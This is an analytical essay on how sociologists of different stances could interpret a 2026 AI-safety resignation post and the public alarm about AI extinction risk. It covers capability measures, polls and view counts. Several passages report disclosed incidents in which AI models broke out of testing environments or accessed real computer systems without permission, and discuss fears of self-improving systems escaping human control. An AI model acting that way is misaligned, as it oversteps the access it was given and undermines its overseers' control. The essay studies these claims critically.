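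To show that somebody's belief is like this, an analyst needs evidence of what the person would have said if the facts had been different, as well as a motive. She can look for people with similar interests who reached different conclusions. Altman and Clegg both represented companies that build AI, but Altman signed the statement about extinction while Clegg played such dangers down, so their shared interest cannot by itself explain what either said. She can also look for people who spoke against their own interests. Hinton gave up his job at Google in 2023, saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He may still be wrong, but his warnings are hard to explain as marketing for Google.

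The origins of a belief matter more when someone offers only an opinion than when they offer an argument. The Center for AI Safety's statement is a single sentence without an argument. Its force depends on the judgement of the people who signed it, so it is reasonable to ask why they did. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked this about an earlier open letter, the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. According to Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not expect an apocalypse, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Counting all those signatures as votes for the danger of extinction therefore overstates support for that view. But a reader can examine Yampolskiy's argument about verifying software without trusting him, so it makes no difference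 where he got it.

### Who may say "panic"

A strict constructionist can study the word "panic" as Adorjan and colleagues studied "Stockholm syndrome", by recording who uses it, about whom and in what arguments. The word is not always an accusation. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote in February 2023 that "Panic is necessary" because people do not deal with a danger to the whole species until they get worked up about it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote him as an example of panic, and he might well accept the description. The constructionist could collect uses of "doomer", "denial" and "complacency" in the same way, and count how often writers who use these words also state their opponents' reasons. But she could not write "during the AI panic of 2023" in her own voice, because that would be a judgement about the threat.

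A contextual constructionist may use the word "panic" herself, but she is then debunking, and must defend both an estimate of the threat and a standard for judging the response. This is often possible for specific claims about the present. If a newspaper reported that AI had already eliminated half of all clerical jobs, she could check the employment figures. For extinction, she would have to choose among estimates that experts dispute, and even a low one might not be enough to show that the fear is excessive. The estimate of 0.05 percent that Bareis and colleagues criticised would still mean four million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed all of the world's eight billion people.

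To call a strong reaction disproportionate, she would therefore have to defend a much lower probability, or show that the proposed measures would not help or would do more harm than good. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues begin to make the last argument when they warn that a global authority powerful enough to control AI could become totalitarian. Anyone who calls the doubters complacent about extinction must also defend an estimate of its probability, because almost any invented probability, multiplied by eight billion lives, will seem to justify almost any measure.

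An analyst who follows the controversy rule would not call the fear of extinction a panic or the doubts about it denial, because both judgements depend on forecasts and causes that experts disagree about. She could still correct details that nobody disputes. For example, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues write that "two out of three" American adults in a 2023 survey saw AI tools as an existential threat, but the figure was 61 percent, which is closer to three out of five.

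## One resignation post of September 2026, written up from each stance

In the second week of September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes the thread at length. In it he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He accused both companies of racing towards systems that improve themselves, and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

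Lichtenberg (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the post passed 100 million views within days. He compares this with 6.1 million views for a "nearly identical" post by Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024 as OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). He concludes that the post's reach and the political climate had changed, but that the argument had not obviously changed.

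His reasoning resembles the constancy assumption in Pfohl's study of child abuse. Lichtenberg takes the warning to have stayed the same while the public's response changed, so he looks to the public for the cause. The inference works only if the two warnings were alike and nothing he leaves out had changed that would affect readers. Lichtenberg is a journalist who never promised to stay neutral about AI, and the word "obviously" leaves him some room. A sociologist who borrowed his comparison would have to check both conditions. She would also have to drop reach from the explanation, because she is trying to explain how many people saw the post.

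### The two posts side by side

Both men resigned from a leading AI company and publicly accused it of neglecting safety. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported at the time that Leike had been disagreeing with the company's leadership. His thread also called building smarter-than-human machines inherently dangerous, which adds to the resemblance.

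But Leike complained about the priorities of one company. Coxon accused two companies, put a date on the possible end of humanity, raised the idea of an industry-wide ban, and reported what senior people told him in private. He also cited an attack that July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both posts are resignations over safety, but their proposals are quite different. Whether they made "the same" claim therefore depends on how broadly an analyst describes them, just as the claim that child abuse had stayed the same depended on how broadly people described abuse.

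Even if Leike's and Coxon's posts were worded identically, the two cases would not be equal. Suppose the shopkeeper sends the council the same letter about drunks in March and in June, and somebody is stabbed in the square in May. The councillors have a better reason to act on the June letter, but a clerk who only compared the two letters would miss it. An analyst who says that only the public mood changed between the two posts has to show that nothing like the stabbing happened between them.

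The view counts also need care. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* gives more than 125 million for Coxon, and IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* gives tens of millions, presumably because reporters looked at different times. A difference in timing could not turn 6 million into 100 million. The greater risk is reading views as agreement, as Lichtenberg does when he writes that "over 100 million accounts" are telling us the public is open to the idea. One person can view a post more than once, and many who saw this one disliked it. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, for example, quotes a user who accused Coxon of offering "zero solutions".

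### What else had changed

Coxon was less prominent than Leike and, according to Mint, had been at Anthropic for only four months. But people who still worked there publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg lists these endorsements among the things that set the episode apart.

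Lichtenberg gives most weight to hostility towards the data centres that AI companies need. In 2024 hardly anyone polled Americans about them. By September 2026, at least 71 percent of respondents in two polls opposed having one in their area, and 77 percent in a third poll worried about electricity prices. He thinks this hostility prepared people for Coxon's message. It may have, but someone who resents a higher electricity bill does not necessarily fear extinction, and he offers no evidence that the people who objected to data centres were the ones who passed the post on.

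Lichtenberg mentions the summer's incidents only in passing, as what prompted a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing development. Mint reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which their models broke out of testing environments or gained access to real computer systems without permission. Coxon called such events "warning shots". Leike had nothing comparable to cite, so the incidents changed both the argument and the circumstances in which people read it.

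AI systems had also become much more capable. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In spring 2024, leading models had a horizon of a few minutes on software tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours.

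A third resignation suggests that capability alone doesn't explain how much attention these posts get. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew roughly one million views in 48 hours. Models were far better then than in May 2024, yet Sharma got a fraction of the attention that Leike had. If readers were responding only to capability, attention should have risen with each resignation.

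The incidents fit the pattern better, because they happened between Sharma's post and Coxon's. So does the anger over data centres, since the polls turned in February and March. Luck fits as well. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it, and he notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. Three posts are too few to separate these explanations. An analyst could learn more by sampling the replies and reposts and counting how many people mentioned hacking, electricity or jobs. People don't always know or state what moved them, but if almost nobody mentioned the incidents, it would be hard to argue that the incidents mattered much.

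### Disputed measures

Anyone who uses METR's figures as context is relying on a measurement that specialists dispute. METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed human experts on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest, and that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three incompatible values in June 2026 and did not consider them robust.

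Others question the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model that can do the shorter ones can therefore do most of the longer ones, so its horizon rises quickly without much improvement. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings, and on Fithian's account nearly three of them, those up to 30 minutes, took little improvement. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

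Lewis (2026) makes a more basic complaint in *General capability*. No measure of AI has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, so nobody can say that one improvement was twice as large as another. An analyst of Coxon's post can still reject the assumption that AI stayed the same, because she needs to know only that the models of 2026 were better than those of 2024, and none of these critics denies that. She would need such a unit only to claim that AI improved enough to account for sixteen times as many views.

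Newer measurements point the same way. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The team had added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving where a computer can check the answer but did worse where the work calls for judgement. Models had designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

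Figures from inside the companies are more modest than the time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed four times out of five on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He thinks extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the length of real tasks agents can handle by more than thirty times. Yet he too calls the current systems impressive, so he and METR agree that AI has improved but disagree about how much.

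The November reports cannot explain what people did in September, because nobody outside the organisations had read them by then. They are relevant to whether Coxon was right to say that progress was not slowing. An analyst who wants to explain why readers believed him can use only what they could have heard at the time, including the incidents and the published time horizons.

### A premise that went out of date

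Some writers still argue that nothing important has changed. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi examined the chain of events that many warnings describe, in which AI improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than people and then turns on them. He reported "exactly zero instances" of the first step and concluded that such warnings mainly distract the public from the power of technology companies.

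This is the constancy assumption in its original form. If the danger is no nearer than it was sixty years ago, when the mathematician I. J. Good first described self-improving machines, then the new alarm must have a social cause, which El Louadi identifies as ideology and a financial bubble. Unlike Spector and Kitsuse on marijuana, he defended the premise with evidence. He pointed out that progress had been smooth, without acceleration, that humans had devised every major design advance, and that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The MMLU figures are weak evidence, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent and models were already answering most of the questions correctly.

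METR contradicted the claim about smooth progress less than a year after it was made. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and reported on 5 November that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the report. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. If METR is right, the change had already begun when El Louadi published, but he could not have known, because it was happening inside a company. A claim that nobody has observed something always depends on who is in a position to observe it.

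The new finding also has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible, that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. People still direct the research, and El Louadi's narrower statement, that no AI has kept redesigning itself without human help, remains true on the published evidence.

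An analyst who relies on him today should therefore write that "by November 2025 no published study had reported sustained self-improvement" and look for later studies before drawing a conclusion. Forecasts that allow for rapid change can go out of date just as quickly. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought that was much too conservative.

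El Louadi also argued that sixty years without a sign of self-improvement should make us more doubtful. But that absence counts against a prediction only if the prediction implied we would have seen signs by now. People who expect self-improvement to begin once AI can do most of a researcher's work would, like El Louadi, have expected no sign of it in 1985 or even 2023, so the absence does not help us choose between the two views.

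### A danger that lies in the future

Best could compare the claim of 50,000 kidnappings a year with records of kidnappings from the same years. Nobody can check Coxon's claim this way, because he himself places the danger in the future. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told CNN, explaining that current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Watters similarly observes in *Expecting AGI*, a study of American newspapers, that artificial general intelligence "exists primarily as a projected future".

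So an analyst who appeals to "the condition" is relying on a proxy for it. Coxon made several claims, and the usual proxies are relevant to different ones.

| Evidence | What it can help to check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of capability | Whether "progress is not slowing" | Whether a more capable system would harm people, and whether they could stop it |
| Incidents | Whether companies always keep their agents within the limits they set | Whether poor security or something about the agents was to blame, and whether later systems would do worse |
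| Forecasts by people in the field | Whether those building AI believe it could kill everyone | Whether they are right |

People often treat one kind of evidence as if it were another. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that some readers take METR's chart as proof that the apocalypse is near, although the chart measures neither the likelihood of an AI takeover nor the number of jobs AI will replace. A longer time horizon makes some routes to catastrophe more feasible, but it has no bearing on what a system would try to do.

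Incidents bear more directly on control, but people describe them differently. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue in an essay for MIT Technology Review that the summer's hacking came down to inadequate security. The Japanese edition carries the essay in *「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender, 2026). They object to the phrase "rogue model" because it shifts responsibility from the company to its product. A strict analyst would find plenty to study in that phrase. Anyone using the incidents as evidence needs to ask whether better security would have been enough, both for these systems and for more capable ones.

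Coxon's most widely repeated sentence is easier to check than the others because it is about what people believe now. An anonymous survey of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could largely settle whether it is true, though confirming that they are afraid would not show that they have reason to be. Hubinger's reply supports the sentence, but he spoke of the next decade and Coxon of the end of this one, several years sooner. The survey in which most AI researchers seemed unworried is of little help because it was not limited to the people Coxon was talking about.

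His accusation that neither company is "acting responsibly" is also partly about the future. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he was worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. Company records showing no past lapses would therefore not be enough to refute him.

### Four versions of the event

A strict constructionist, who studies claims alone, might write this:

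In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and denied that this was a marketing stunt. He told Axios that he had left before his shares vested. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Another user objected that Coxon offered no solutions. Coxon's thread mentions a temporary ban on improving models. Coxon called that summer's hacking incidents "warning shots", while Gebru and Bender attributed them to poor security.

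She does not write "although his thread mentions a temporary ban", because "although" would imply that the objection was unfair. She can show how Coxon anticipates the charge of self-interest by denying it and mentioning the shares. She can also report the view counts, but she can't explain why his was higher than Leike's.

A contextual constructionist may use evidence about AI and about the public:

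When Leike warned that safety was being neglected, leading models could manage software tasks of a few minutes and few Americans had thought about data centres. By the time Coxon resigned, models could complete some tasks that take people hours, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their systems had entered outside computers without permission, and most Americans opposed a data centre in their area. Coxon could cite the incidents, and colleagues still at Anthropic backed him. These changes probably made his warning more believable and gave reporters more reason to cover it.

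The first three sentences are easy to support. The "probably" in the last sentence needs evidence about readers and reporters, such as the sample of replies described above. It also needs an explanation of why Sharma, who also wrote after models had improved, got so little attention.

A debunker's best target is Coxon's timetable, since he told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027:

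> Coxon's timetable does not fit what AI can do. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By Naam's figures, they succeed four times in five only on tasks that would take a person a quarter of an hour or less. METR's staff could not use any of the tests that models designed for them. An old argument frightened the public because people were already angry about electricity prices.

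A critic can examine the middle sentences and will notice that OpenAI's figure for those tasks rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. To defend the conclusion about 2027, the debunker would have to say how fast this rise will continue and how capable a system must be before people could lose control of it. The last sentence depends on the argument being old, on anger about electricity having spread it, and on a judgement of disproportion. None of the figures above supports any of these.

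An analyst who follows the controversy rule, suspending judgement only where experts disagree, could write:

AI systems could do much more in September 2026 than in May 2024, and some had entered computer systems without permission. Coxon's critics and supporters agree on this. They disagree about whether the incidents were early signs of a loss of control or failures of ordinary security, how far good test results carry over to real research, and whether a self-improving system would kill people. Coxon thinks the danger could arrive within a few years. Naam thinks the forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading charts.

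She avoids Lichtenberg's mistake because everyone accepts that AI has changed. But she cannot explain the response by saying that people recognised a real danger or were swept up in a false one. She can still investigate whether the incidents drew attention to Coxon, since nobody disputes that they took place.

The table sets out what each analyst may say about the post, what she may not, and what she has to prove.

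| Stance | May say | May not say | Must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Coxon cited an attack on Hugging Face and called for costlier measures than Leike did. | The post spread because AI had become more dangerous, or because people were angry about data centres. | What each man wrote and when, who replied, and how she counted views. |
| Contextual | The summer's incidents helped the post to spread. | The argument was the same, so the public mood must explain the response. | That readers knew of the incidents and that these affected them, apart from data centres and luck. |
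| Debunking | Coxon's date of 2027 is far too early. | The fear is groundless because no AI has yet escaped control for good. | How fast AI is improving at real work, what a loss of control would require, and, if she calls the public's reaction excessive, how strongly people should have reacted. |
| Controversy rule | Models were much more capable than in 2024. | Coxon was alarmist, or Coxon was right. | That people with the means to find the accepted points false have checked them and agree. |

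The strict analyst's account will still be accurate in 2028. The others will have to revisit theirs, though the end of 2027 may settle less than they hope. If things are not out of control by then, Coxon can reply that he said they "could" be, and the debunker will need a reason to think the chance was always small.
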